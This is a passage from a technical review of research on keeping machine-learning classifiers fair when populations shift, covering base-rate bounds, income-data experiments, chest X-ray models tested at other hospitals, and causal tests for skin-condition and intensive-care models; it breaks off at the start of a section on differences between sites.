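where B_A and B_B are the largest changes in base rate that the team considers possible. If group A's base rate cannot change and group B's can change by 20 points, the bound in the opening example is 0 + 0 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12, exactly the gap that appeared. If both base rates rise by 20 points, the bound is 0.24 although the actual gap is zero. The bound allows for the groups moving in opposite directions, so it can be far too pessimistic when they move together.

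The bound also shows that accuracy and stability conflict. A model that separates positives from negatives better has a larger TPR − FPR, so its acceptance rate changes more when the base rate changes.

Chen and colleagues prove a separate bound for cases where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. This bound is loosest for groups with an acceptance rate near 50%. They compare both bounds with the behaviour of linear classifiers on about 1.6 million census records. For changes between 2014 and 2018, the base-rate bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude. For moves between states, the bound on demographic parity was useful only at some decision thresholds. The bounds cannot simply be added when inputs and base rates change together, as they often do between hospitals.

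### Estimating fairness without new labels

A team can check demographic parity in a new population without labels by comparing the model's acceptance rates across groups. To measure accuracy and predictive value, it normally needs labels from that population. Asiaee and Aryan show that, under their assumption, the team can estimate both using labels from the source population and only inputs and group membership from the target population.

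The true and false positive rates come from the source data. Rearranging the acceptance formula then gives the target base rate:

π = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In group B, the model now accepts 50% of people, so the base rate is π = (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.50. The team can then use π to calculate the predictive value and the overall error rate, which is π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR. Another method of estimating π starts with the source base rate, adjusts each person's predicted probability to match it, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

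Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies sampling error. With 500 people in group B, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the acceptance rate but about 3.7 points for the estimated base rate, even if the error rates are known exactly. The estimate is less precise for weaker models and undefined when TPR equals FPR.

The method assumes that any change in the acceptance rate comes from a change in the base rate. Suppose group B's base rate is still 30%, but a redesigned questionnaire makes people's answers look more like those of high earners. If the false positive rate rises from 20% to 37%, the model again accepts 50% of the group. The team would estimate a base rate of 50% and conclude that equalized odds still holds, even though the false positive rate has nearly doubled. The team could detect the mistake by collecting labels for a small sample of the new population.

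#### Restoring demographic parity

Asiaee and Aryan use the estimated base rates to choose a separate threshold for each group so that the acceptance rates match. They first correct each predicted probability for the new base rate, using Bayes' rule as in the correction for CLIP's class frequencies. If a group's base rate rises from 30% to 50%, a predicted probability of 40% becomes 61%.

They tested the method on Adult, the income dataset from the label error experiments, after resampling it to give the two sexes different base rates. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the demographic parity gap:

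| Base rates in the two groups | Original model | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 85.5 / 0.149 | 85.0 / 0.004 |
| 15% and 40% | 84.6 / 0.189 | 82.1 / 0.013 |
| 8% and 45% | – / 0.216 | 80.6 / 0.006 |

The gap of 0.149 in the first row is too large to come from base rates alone. If the model had the same error rates for men and women, base rates five points apart could produce a gap of at most 0.05, so the model must also have made errors at different rates for the two groups.

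Correcting the probabilities does little to improve parity. On synthetic data, the gap fell from 0.106 to 0.020 with the correction and to 0.023 without it. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks people within a group, so the model accepts the same people at any given acceptance rate. The correction mainly helps to choose the shared acceptance rate.

On the same synthetic data, the new thresholds also raised the equalized odds gap (the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates) from 0.029 to about 0.15, and lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 81.0%. The resampling of Adult kept the features of each group's positives and negatives the same by design, so the test does not show how often this holds in real populations.

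### How wrong labels break the guarantee

The theorem concerns true labels, not recorded ones. Suppose 40% of one group's positives have a negative label, as in the earlier audit example, and this error rate is the same in the source and target. A perfect model accepts these people, and the audit counts each of them as a false positive. They make up 0.4π of the group and the true negatives make up 1 − π, so

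measured FPR = 0.4π / (0.4π + 1 − π).

At a true base rate of 50%, the measured false positive rate is again 28.6%. At 20%, it is 0.08/0.88 = 9.1%. The true false positive rate is zero in both populations. If the other group's labels are correct, an auditor would see the fairness gap shrink by almost 20 percentage points without any change in the model's real errors.

The guarantee fails because some of the people recorded as negative are mislabelled positives. When the base rate changes, their share of the recorded negatives changes too, and so does the distribution of features among people with a negative label. Asiaee and Aryan's assumption can therefore hold for the true labels but fail for the recorded ones, even if the rate of mislabelling stays the same.

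The measured true positive rate is more reliable here. Everyone with a positive label is truly positive, so if the mislabelling is random among positives, the measured rate equals the true one at every base rate. Equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, would then still hold when base rates change, even when measured on the recorded data. This no longer holds if some negatives also have positive labels, or if the positives that annotators miss are mostly ones the model also tends to miss.

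Wrong labels also distort the estimate of the new base rate. Suppose the model from the opening example, whose actual true and false positive rates are 80% and 20%, is evaluated on source data where 40% of group B's positives are wrongly labelled negative. At the source base rate of 30%, the measured false positive rate is (0.12 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) / 0.82 = 28.8%. If the model later accepts 50% of the group, the estimated base rate is (0.50 − 0.288) / (0.80 − 0.288) = 41%. This is below the true base rate of 50% but above the 30% of the group that the same annotators would label positive in the new data.

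### Training a model to keep its predictions stable

Instead of correcting a model after the population changes, a team can try to make it less sensitive beforehand. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, start from a bound that holds for every kind of shift:

target gap ≤ source gap + change in A's mean prediction + change in B's mean prediction.

The gap here is the difference between the groups' mean predictions, and both changes are absolute values. The bound holds because two averages cannot move further apart than the total distance they move. Like Chen and colleagues' bound, it overestimates the change in the gap when both groups move in the same direction.

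A team cannot calculate the two changes without target data. Jiang and colleagues replace them with a penalty on how much each group's mean prediction would change if the model's weights changed slightly. They show that any distribution shift is equivalent to altering the source examples until they match the target, and argue that some change to the weights would have the same effect on the model's average loss. A model whose predictions are stable under small changes to its weights should therefore also be stable under small distribution shifts.

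For each group, the penalty is

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [mean prediction with weights θ + ε] − [mean prediction with weights θ],

where θ stands for the current weights, ε for a change to them, and ρ for the largest change allowed. Finding the worst change exactly would be slow, so they use an approximation. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the penalty is about ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the group's mean prediction with respect to the weights. Training then minimises the ordinary prediction loss plus λ times the sum of the source gap and the two penalties, where λ sets how much fairness counts.

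#### A gap in the argument

Jiang and colleagues' proof shows that some weight change matches a given shift, but it does not show that this change is smaller than ρ. The proof assumes a small shift and treats the effect of the weights as linear, which leaves one equation with many unknowns. This equation has a solution whenever the gradient is not zero, but the solution may require a large weight change.

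The penalty can increase the weight change needed to match a shift's effect. In an invented example, a shift raises a group's mean prediction by 0.12. If the gradient has length 2, the smallest weight change with the same effect has length 0.06, which is within a limit of ρ = 0.1. If training reduces the gradient's length to 0.5 but the shift still has the same effect, the matching weight change has length 0.24 and exceeds the limit. The penalty has fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, which is less than the actual change of 0.12. Jiang and colleagues find that a larger ρ does not always improve fairness.

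If only base rates change, keeping acceptance rates stable also limits how informative the model can be. When one group's base rate rises by 20 points, the acceptance gap stays within five points only if TPR − FPR is at most 0.25, compared with 0.6 in the opening example.

#### Results on income and employment data

The method still worked well in several tests. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a network trained without a fairness correction, one with only a penalty on the source gap, and one with adversarial training, in which a second network tries to identify a person's group from the predictions. They created synthetic shifts in Adult by sampling the source and target from different distributions along the inputs' main direction of variation. They also used real differences between years and between states. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the demographic parity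 gap between men and women in percentage points:

| Method | Adult, mild shift | Adult, strong shift | Income, 2016 to 2018 | Income, Michigan to California | Income, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.1 / 15.1 | 82.1 / 15.2 | 77.8 / 3.3 | 75.6 / 5.2 | 78.6 / 3.8 |
| Source-gap penalty | 80.6 / 3.8 | 80.6 / 3.7 | 77.7 / 2.1 | 75.5 / 2.9 | 77.8 / 2.7 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8 / 0.8 | 79.0 / 1.3 | 75.9 / 2.4 | 73.4 / 1.0 | 75.9 / 2.1 |
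| Jiang and colleagues | 78.8 / 0.4 | 80.2 / 1.8 | 77.5 / 1.4 | 74.6 / 1.4 | 77.6 / 1.9 |

Some of these tests provide little evidence about fairness under shift. On Adult, the uncorrected model's gap was almost the same under mild and strong shifts, so the stronger shift did not make the fairness problem harder. On the newer income data, the new method's gap was 0.7 points smaller than the source-gap penalty's when the year changed, and 0.8 points smaller with no shift. Its advantage may therefore come from stronger regularisation in general.

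The move from Michigan to California is better evidence, because the advantage over the source-gap penalty grew to 1.5 points. Adversarial training had a slightly smaller gap there but was less accurate. In the employment data, even the uncorrected model had a gap of only 0.7 points after the same move, so there was little for any method to improve.

### Using unlabelled data from the new population

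*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Che and colleagues, 2022) presents another method, which uses unlabelled target data during training. An earlier version of the model labels the examples it is confident about, and the current version learns to give the same labels when the inputs are slightly altered, for example by cropping an image. The method gives more weight to groups with few confident predictions because, without this weighting, such training can improve accuracy for some groups more than others.

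An and colleagues aim mainly at equalized odds, and their explanation shows how it can fail even when base rates stay the same. Suppose an income model's error rates differ between men and women by 2 points among employees and by 20 points among the self-employed, in the same direction. If 90% of people in every group are employees, the overall gap is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points. If half are self-employed, the gap rises to 11 points. Asiaee and Aryan's theorem does not apply here because the features of positives and negatives have changed.

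In one experiment, the team trained models to classify gender in one collection of face photographs and tested them on another, with race as the protected attribute. A model trained with an established fairness method had an equalized odds gap of 2.4 points on the first collection and 9.8 on the second. The new method reduced the gap on the second collection to 5.7 points and raised accuracy there from 74.4% to 85.5%. An income model trained to be fair in California became unfair in other states, and the new method reduced its unfairness in most of them.

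The method helped less on tabular data than on images. Cropping a photograph doesn't change the person's gender, but it is harder to know which changes to a census record preserve the correct label. When Jiang and colleagues tried the method on the Adult dataset, a demographic parity gap of about 10 points remained, although the method was not designed to reduce it.

### Changes in the size of each group

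Group proportions can change while base rates within each group stay the same. This changes a fixed model's overall acceptance rate but not its demographic parity gap. If a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40% as the population shifts from entirely the first group to entirely the second.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness using the fact that a model satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall acceptance rate is the same for every mix of groups. They train 30 logistic regressions on data reweighted to different mixes, then combine them so that the acceptance rate stays close to a chosen target. After training on California, the combined model's acceptance rate stayed closest to the target in all 11 other states tested. The rate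 still varied somewhat, since those states differ from California in more than racial composition. On Adult, reducing unfairness to a low level lowered accuracy more than it did with competing methods. The guarantee covers only changes in group size, so a 12-point gap could still open if one group's base rate rose.

Group proportions can also mislead researchers about whether wrong labels are to blame. Blum and Stangl showed in earlier theoretical work that when training labels are biased against a group, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate on the true labels. A companion paper, *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026), shows that the same gain can occur with correct labels if the training data have too few people from one group, since the constraint may partly make up for the shortage. Researchers could therefore mistake the effect of this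 shortage for evidence of label bias.

They illustrate this with 1,000 Adult records, of which 5% are from women, and a test population that is half women. A fairness constraint raised accuracy from the ordinary model's 74.8% to 76.2%, but giving women's records more weight raised it to 77.5%. The argument is sound, but the example is weak. In another of the paper's experiments, with the same number of records but only 1% from women, the ordinary model reached 82.3%. The paper does not explain why the ordinary model did so much worse with more women in the training data.

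### Learning new tasks over time

Employers may also want a model to screen applicants for new kinds of job without retraining it from scratch. *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2023) studies this with online biographies from 28 occupations. The model learns about five occupations at a time. It keeps a few examples from earlier occupations to avoid forgetting them, and tries to remove information about gender from the features it learns.

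After the last stage, one version classified 94.4% of biographies correctly, and the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.044. A standard incremental method had an accuracy of 97.7% and a gap of 0.095. Another method had a gap of 0.045 but an accuracy of 17.9%, because it could no longer classify most occupations. A model that is usually wrong can still have a small gap, so the gap means little without the accuracy. The experiment also changes the set of labels at each stage, which is a different problem from a change in how common one label is.

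### The role of pre-training in these studies

Asiaee and Aryan's theorem also applies to fine-tuned and zero-shot models, because its proof doesn't depend on how a model learned its scores. If such a model has inherited a gap in its true error rates, a pure change in base rates won't widen or close it.

None of these studies tests the effect of pre-training. Chen and colleagues mention reusing pre-trained models as a motive but test linear classifiers. Asiaee and Aryan, Jiang and colleagues, and Taturyan and colleagues train logistic regressions, decision trees or small neural networks on the task data. An and colleagues use a standard image network, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi use a feature encoder for text, but both studies compare training methods without varying the pre-training data.

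## Chest X-ray classifiers corrected for fairness and moved to other hospitals

When a hospital adopts a classifier built elsewhere, the base rates usually change together with the scanners, the patients and the way doctors record diagnoses. Theorems about base rates alone cannot predict whether the classifier will stay fair. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) corrected chest X-ray classifiers for fairness on one hospital's data and then tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. (Yang later led the CheXzero study.)

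The source dataset was MIMIC, from Boston. The five target datasets, which together contain almost 500,000 images, were CheXpert from Stanford, NIH and SIIM from Bethesda, PadChest from Alicante and VinDr from Hanoi. Each model had one of four tasks: recognising pleural effusion, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or the absence of any finding.

All the models were DenseNet-121 networks that started from the same weights, pre-trained on ImageNet. The study therefore tests a change of population, and it cannot show whether pre-training contributed to any unfairness. Yang and colleagues compared six ways of training:

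- Ordinary training minimises the average error.
- ReSample draws equally often from each group.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.
- DANN trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the classifier's features, and trains the classifier to make it fail.
- CDANN does the same but takes the diagnosis into account.
- Weight averaging combines the weights from successive training steps and ignores groups.

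The study trained 3,456 models, covering every combination of four tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. It measured the fairness gap as a difference in underdiagnosis rates throughout, as in the CheXzero study. It compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, Black patients with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

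Base rates varied widely between age groups and between hospitals. These figures come from the study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023):

| Share of X-rays with the label | Boston, 18–40 | Boston, over 80 | Stanford, 18–40 | Stanford, over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 64.0% | 23.3% | 20.5% | 3.7% |
| Pleural effusion | 8.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 44.2% |
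| Pneumothorax | 3.6% | 3.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Cardiomegaly | 6.8% | 22.9% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

In Boston, pneumothorax is about equally common in the youngest and oldest patients. At Stanford, it is two and a half times as common in the youngest as in the oldest, so what a model learns about age at one hospital can be wrong at the other.

### Demographic information and fairness gaps in Boston

Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Yang and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could predict age, race or sex from each model's frozen features. Among models trained for the same task, those whose features allowed more accurate predictions tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.81 for cardiomegaly and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex.

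They interpret this as evidence of a shortcut. A model that has learned that heart enlargement is more common in old age can raise every older patient's score, whatever the heart looks like, and will then miss more cases in young patients. The correlation is consistent with this interpretation but does not prove it, because the models also differed in training settings that could affect both the features and the gap.

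The researchers also balanced the test data so that every combination of age and race had the same share of sick patients. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained. The remaining gaps are weaker evidence against base rates as a cause than they may appear, because the base-rate theorem implies that rebalancing the test data would not by itself remove a gap that a model acquired by training on unequal base rates.

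### Corrections at the source

The corrections worked on new images from Boston. With ordinary training, the false negative rate for cardiomegaly differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap with little change in AUC, and ReSample reduced gaps in some cases. The researchers found much the same pattern in smaller studies of skin and eye images, although the skin models had gaps of less than two points even before correction.

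For "no finding", fairer models, meaning those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups, tended to have larger gaps in calibration (the correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex). A model is well calibrated for a group if, among patients given a 30% probability, about 30% have the label. The conflict arises because base rates differ between groups. Accurate probabilities can lead to more missed cases in the group where a disease is rarer, as in the earlier shared-threshold example. Raising that group's scores reduces the missed cases but makes the probabilities too high.

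### Performance carried over better than fairness

Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but a small fairness gap in Boston was a much less reliable sign of a small gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues correlated the models' gaps in Boston with their gaps on the external data for each of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping. The correlation was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

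For effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For pneumothorax in Black women and White men, it was −0.50, and models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. As with the prompted language models, a high correlation does not mean the gaps stayed the same size.

The negative result is less certain than the positive one. Its p-value of 0.0044 implies that about 30 models were compared, and a sample that small is compatible with a correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and −0.2. Only MIMIC and CheXpert record race, so this comparison depends entirely on patients from Stanford, where CheXpert was collected. According to the preprint's figures, CheXpert contains about 270 X-rays in total of Black women with a pneumothorax.

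A model's AUC can hold up at a new hospital even when its error rates change, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH data still had an AUC above 0.82 for oedema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford. But at the threshold chosen on NIH data, the share of oedema cases it found fell from 42.4% at NIH to 0.8% at Stanford. For cardiomegaly, the share fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. Another network found a larger share of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) cases at Stanford than at NIH, 70.0% compared with 49.5%.

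In the cross-hospital tests of *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, models typically still found most sick patients but mistook many more healthy people for sick ones. Whether a model misses more sick patients or flags more healthy people at a new hospital depends on the hospitals and the disease. If its scores fall more for women than for men, missed cases will usually increase more among women, even if the model ranks patients within each sex as well as before.

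Yang and colleagues also describe choosing thresholds separately for each dataset to maximise F1, a measure that combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. If they did this for the external hospitals too, some of the change in fairness may come from the new thresholds. A hospital without labelled X-rays could not choose its threshold this way.

Differences in the labels can also change the measured results. In the 2026 study, DenseNet's AUC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 at VinDr on the ten findings they shared, partly because VinDr's labels are cleaner, according to the study. A measured fairness gap could likewise appear or disappear because a new hospital labels one group's X-rays more accurately, even if the model's real errors stay the same.

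### Which group's error rate changed

To analyse a changed gap, Yang and colleagues split it into three parts. For women and men, the formula is

target gap = source gap + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate.

One of their examples goes in the opposite direction, from Stanford to Boston. An ordinary model for "no finding" had a gap of −0.1 points at Stanford, so it wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy about equally often. In Boston, this error was 3.9 points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men than at Stanford. The paper gives the new gap as 3.2 points, although the rounded figures add up to 3.0.

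In this example, the model became worse for both groups after the move, and much worse for women. A remedy would need to address whatever made it fail on the Boston women. The same gap between men and women could have appeared if the model had become three points better for men and had not changed for women. The hospital would then have no new harm to women to correct, though it might still want to extend the improvement to them.

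The formula is true by definition, so it shows where the change occurs but not why. The "no finding" label applies to 10.0% of Stanford's X-rays and 39.8% of Boston's, so the hospitals may differ in which patients they scan or how they assign the label, as well as in their equipment. Separating these causes requires further tests. The calculation also requires labels from the new hospital. Across the tasks and groups they examined, Yang and colleagues found that the unequal effect of the move was a significant part of the target gap, so removing the source gap was not enough to eliminate it.

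### Choosing a model that reveals less about its patients

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that need only source data. They first discarded models whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to choose one of the remaining models and compared that model's fairness gap at the new hospital with the smallest gap any available model achieved there. They repeated this for 42 combinations of hospital, task and patient grouping.

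Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN came closest to the best available result.

The evidence for this advice is weaker than the p-values suggest. The paper reports p = 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for the better of the two feature-based rules, compared with choosing the smallest source gap. As with the CheXzero p-values, such a small value must come from comparing random resamples, not the 42 results themselves. If the test compared two sets of 1,000 resamples, this p-value means the recommended rule did better in about 76% of random pairs. The corresponding figure for DANN against ordinary training is about 80%. These results favour the advice but leave a real possibility that the advantage is due to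 chance.

The paper reports the size of the benefit in percentage points only in a chart. Trafton's MIT News article, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes models trained with methods such as DANN as slightly fairer on new patients than those trained with methods such as GroupDRO. In the same article, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients, and to train on their own data when they have enough. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of such models and relied on the developer's assessment.

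### The case against hiding group membership

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that removing demographic information from a model can create new bias. (Parikh also led the segmentation study with the shrunken masks.) They distinguish two goals. Let Z be the model's features, A the demographic group and Y the true label.

Marginal invariance requires the features to have the same distribution in every group, P(Z | A) = P(Z), so nobody could guess a patient's group from them better than chance. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among patients with the same label, P(Z | Y, A) = P(Z | Y). For example, sick men must have the same feature distribution as sick women, and healthy men the same as healthy women.

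If the classifier takes only Z as input and uses one threshold for all groups, marginal invariance guarantees demographic parity, because groups with the same feature distribution receive positive predictions at the same rate. Class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds, because the same reasoning applies separately to sick and healthy patients.

Marginal invariance causes trouble when base rates differ. Suppose 40 of 100 people in one group are sick and 20 of 100 in another, and the model calls 30 people sick in each. It must miss at least ten sick people in the first group and wrongly diagnose at least ten healthy people in the second. A different number of positive predictions would only move errors from one group to the other. In general, if e_a is the share of wrong predictions in group a and π_a its base rate, demographic parity implies

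e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

The bound applies only to the total error across groups, so all of that error can fall on one group. When base rates differ between groups, a model that satisfies demographic parity must also violate equalized odds, unless its predictions are unrelated to the true labels.

An accurate model therefore has to encode some demographic information. In this example, a single feature that recorded only whether a person was sick would predict the person's group with an AUC of 0.60. Class-conditional invariance permits such a feature, but it has a different drawback when disease is more severe in one group, because the features must then leave out the difference in severity. It also generally conflicts with calibration within each group.

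#### Results on tables and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tested both goals on five tabular datasets and two CheXpert tasks. To make base rates differ more, they removed half the positive examples from the group with the lower rate, in both the training and the test data. They then used a method that transforms the features until the groups' distributions match, either overall or within each label. "Group AUC" is the accuracy with which the best of several classifiers could identify the group from the features:

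| Dataset and training | Task AUC | Group AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, marginal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Oedema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Oedema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Oedema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

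On the Adult dataset, marginal alignment almost removed the parity gap between men and women but widened the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. The equalized odds gap also grew in three of the other four tabular datasets. The result depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5, marginal alignment reduced Adult's equalized odds gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model made so few positive predictions.

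It is less certain that class-conditional alignment succeeds on Adult. The equalized odds gap is 0.08 in the main results, but between 0.41 and 0.48 in an appendix table of individual training runs for the same method and base rates. The appendix and main results agree for marginal alignment, so this discrepancy does not affect the central objection.

On the X-rays, both kinds of alignment narrowed the equalized odds gap. For marginal alignment, a moderate strength worked better than the greatest strength. These are the results for oedema:

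| Strength of marginal alignment | Task AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | 0.147 | 0.102 |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.009 | 0.048 |

Cardiomegaly showed the same pattern, with an equalized odds gap of 0.092 without alignment, 0.010 at moderate strength and 0.051 at the greatest.

The acceptance formula from the income example explains why the gap first shrinks and then grows. In the test data, the base rates of oedema were 20.5% for women and 30.9% for men. A model with an AUC of 0.84 typically has a true positive rate about 50 points above its false positive rate. If men and women had the same true and false positive rates, the parity gap would be about 0.104 × 0.5, or five points. The ordinary model's gap was 14.7 points, far more than the difference in base rates could account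 for, and the strongest alignment reduced it to well below five.

### How far the two studies conflict

Yang and colleagues chose among models that still contained demographic information and discarded those that had lost much accuracy. Parikh and colleagues made the features as invariant as they could. The oedema results suggest that both can be right, because removing some demographic information reduced the gap in error rates, but removing more increased it again.

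The two papers disagree more about why DANN helps. Yang and colleagues describe it as removing demographic information. When Parikh and colleagues trained DANN on CheXpert, other classifiers could still identify a patient's sex from the features with an AUC of about 0.95. Yet the equalized odds gaps were 0.033 for oedema and 0.037 for cardiomegaly, compared with about 0.10 and 0.09 for ordinary training in the main experiment. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because these methods remove the information only partially. DANN may mildly constrain the model. If so, strengthening it until the group can't be identified from the features could undo the benefit.

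The objection matters more for age than for sex. In the Boston data, the share of X-rays with no finding differs by 40.7 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients, so a model that satisfied demographic parity for age would have a combined error rate of at least 40.7%. The difference between women and men is only 5.4 points. Features that reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly therefore contain far more information about sex than the difference in base rates requires, while features that reveal age may partly reflect real disease. Yang and colleagues allow for this when they write that a model's reliance on a demographic attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect.

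Whether group information is worth keeping also depends on the new hospital. Jones and Glocker prove that when the test and training data have the same distribution, a method cannot remove group information that an ordinary model would use without losing something useful for prediction. Removing it can help only if the link between group and label changes. The link between age and pneumothorax changes between Boston and Stanford, whereas effusion is more common in older patients at both hospitals.

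Parikh and colleagues did not test their X-ray models at another hospital, so their results do not directly contradict the advice to select models that encode less about a patient's group. But the results suggest a better measurement, which is how well the group can be predicted from the features among sick patients and among healthy patients separately. This would avoid penalising a model merely for detecting a disease that is more common in one group. Using this measurement to select from the 3,456 models, then comparing the chosen models at the other five sites, would show whether it predicts fairness better than the original rule.

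## Skin conditions and intensive care: finding out which shift broke fairness

When a model's fairness gap changes at a new hospital, comparing error rates shows which group was affected but not which difference between the hospitals caused the change. Schrouff and colleagues developed statistical tests to narrow down the cause and applied them to two medical models, one that identifies skin conditions from photographs and one that predicts long stays in intensive care.

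### A skin model moved from the United States to Colombia

The skin model distinguishes 26 common conditions, plus an "other" category, using one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service, which diagnoses patients remotely, covering 17 sites in two US states. They then tested it on 1,924 other US cases and, unchanged, on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table gives top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition is among the model's three most probable, averaged over ten training runs:

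| Age | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The largest gap between age groups rose from 1.05 percentage points in the US data to 12.86 in the Colombian data. The youngest and oldest Colombian groups in the table have 314 and 226 patients, so the standard error of the difference between them is about 3.8 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between men and women was about one point in both countries, and the gap between skin types was about six points in both, although only 53 of the US test cases had the darkest types.

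The network started from BiT-L, a general-purpose image model, so bias from pre-training could have contributed to the failure. Since all ten runs used BiT-L, the experiment cannot show whether it did.

### An intensive-care model moved to cardiac units

The other model uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will exceed three days. Schrouff and colleagues developed it on records of 17,641 patients from the medical, surgical and trauma units of a Boston hospital, and tested it on 10,442 from the hospital's two cardiac units. The supplement describes no pre-training, so this case concerns only a change of population.

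Overall accuracy was slightly higher in the cardiac units (79.7%) than in the general units (78.6%). The largest gap between age groups stayed at about seven points, but the pattern across ages changed. In the general units, accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was five points lower than for the youngest adults, while in the cardiac units it was slightly higher. The gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7.

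This is weaker evidence of a fairness failure than the skin results. The main text lists equalized odds among the measures that did not carry over, but the supplement reports no significant difference in equalized odds between the two kinds of unit.

### How the tests work

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the skin graph, age and sex influence which condition a person has, and all three influence the photographs.
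2. Add a variable S for the site. An arrow from S to another variable means that the variable differs between sites even among cases with the same causes.
3. For each variable, reweight the cases so that its causes have the same distribution at both sites.
4. Test whether the variable's average still differs between sites. If it does, draw the arrow from S.
5. Compare the arrows with the conditions under which each fairness measure carries over.

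Suppose a skin condition affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients at both sites. Younger people make up 70% of patients at the first site and 40% at the second, so the overall rates are 16% and 22%. Weighting the two age groups equally gives a rate of 20% at both sites, so there is no reason to draw an arrow from the site to the condition. If the condition instead affected 40% of older patients at the second site, the reweighted rates would be 20% and 25%, and a sufficiently sensitive test would add the arrow.

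When there are several causes, Schrouff and colleagues train a classifier to predict each case's site from those causes. They give a case more weight if its causes are more typical of the other site. They cap the weights at ten, because a few very large weights can dominate the average, and repeat the test on random resamples.

An image has too many pixels to test one by one, so they train a model on the source data to predict the condition from the photographs and compare its outputs at the two sites.

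### Conditions for each fairness measure

In the table, V stands for the model's inputs, Y for the label, A for the group and S for the site. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Measure | Carries over if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among people with the same inputs | Y ⊥ S given V | The same inputs imply the same chance of each label at both sites |
| Demographic parity gap | V ⊥ S given A | Each group has the same distribution of inputs at both sites |
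| Equalized odds gap | V ⊥ S given Y and A | People with the same label and group have the same distribution of inputs at both sites |

The condition for equalized odds holds when only base rates change. The condition for demographic parity works in the same way. If a group's inputs have the same distribution at both sites, an unchanged model accepts the same share of that group.

The condition for the error rate applies only to people with the same inputs, but a group's average accuracy also depends on how many of its members have inputs that are hard to classify. The accuracy gap between age groups, which widened in Colombia, is guaranteed to be the same at both sites only if the joint distribution of inputs and labels within each age group is also the same. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a gap can also stay the same if several changes cancel out.

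### What differed between the sites

In the skin data, the tests found arrows from the site to all three parts of the graph:

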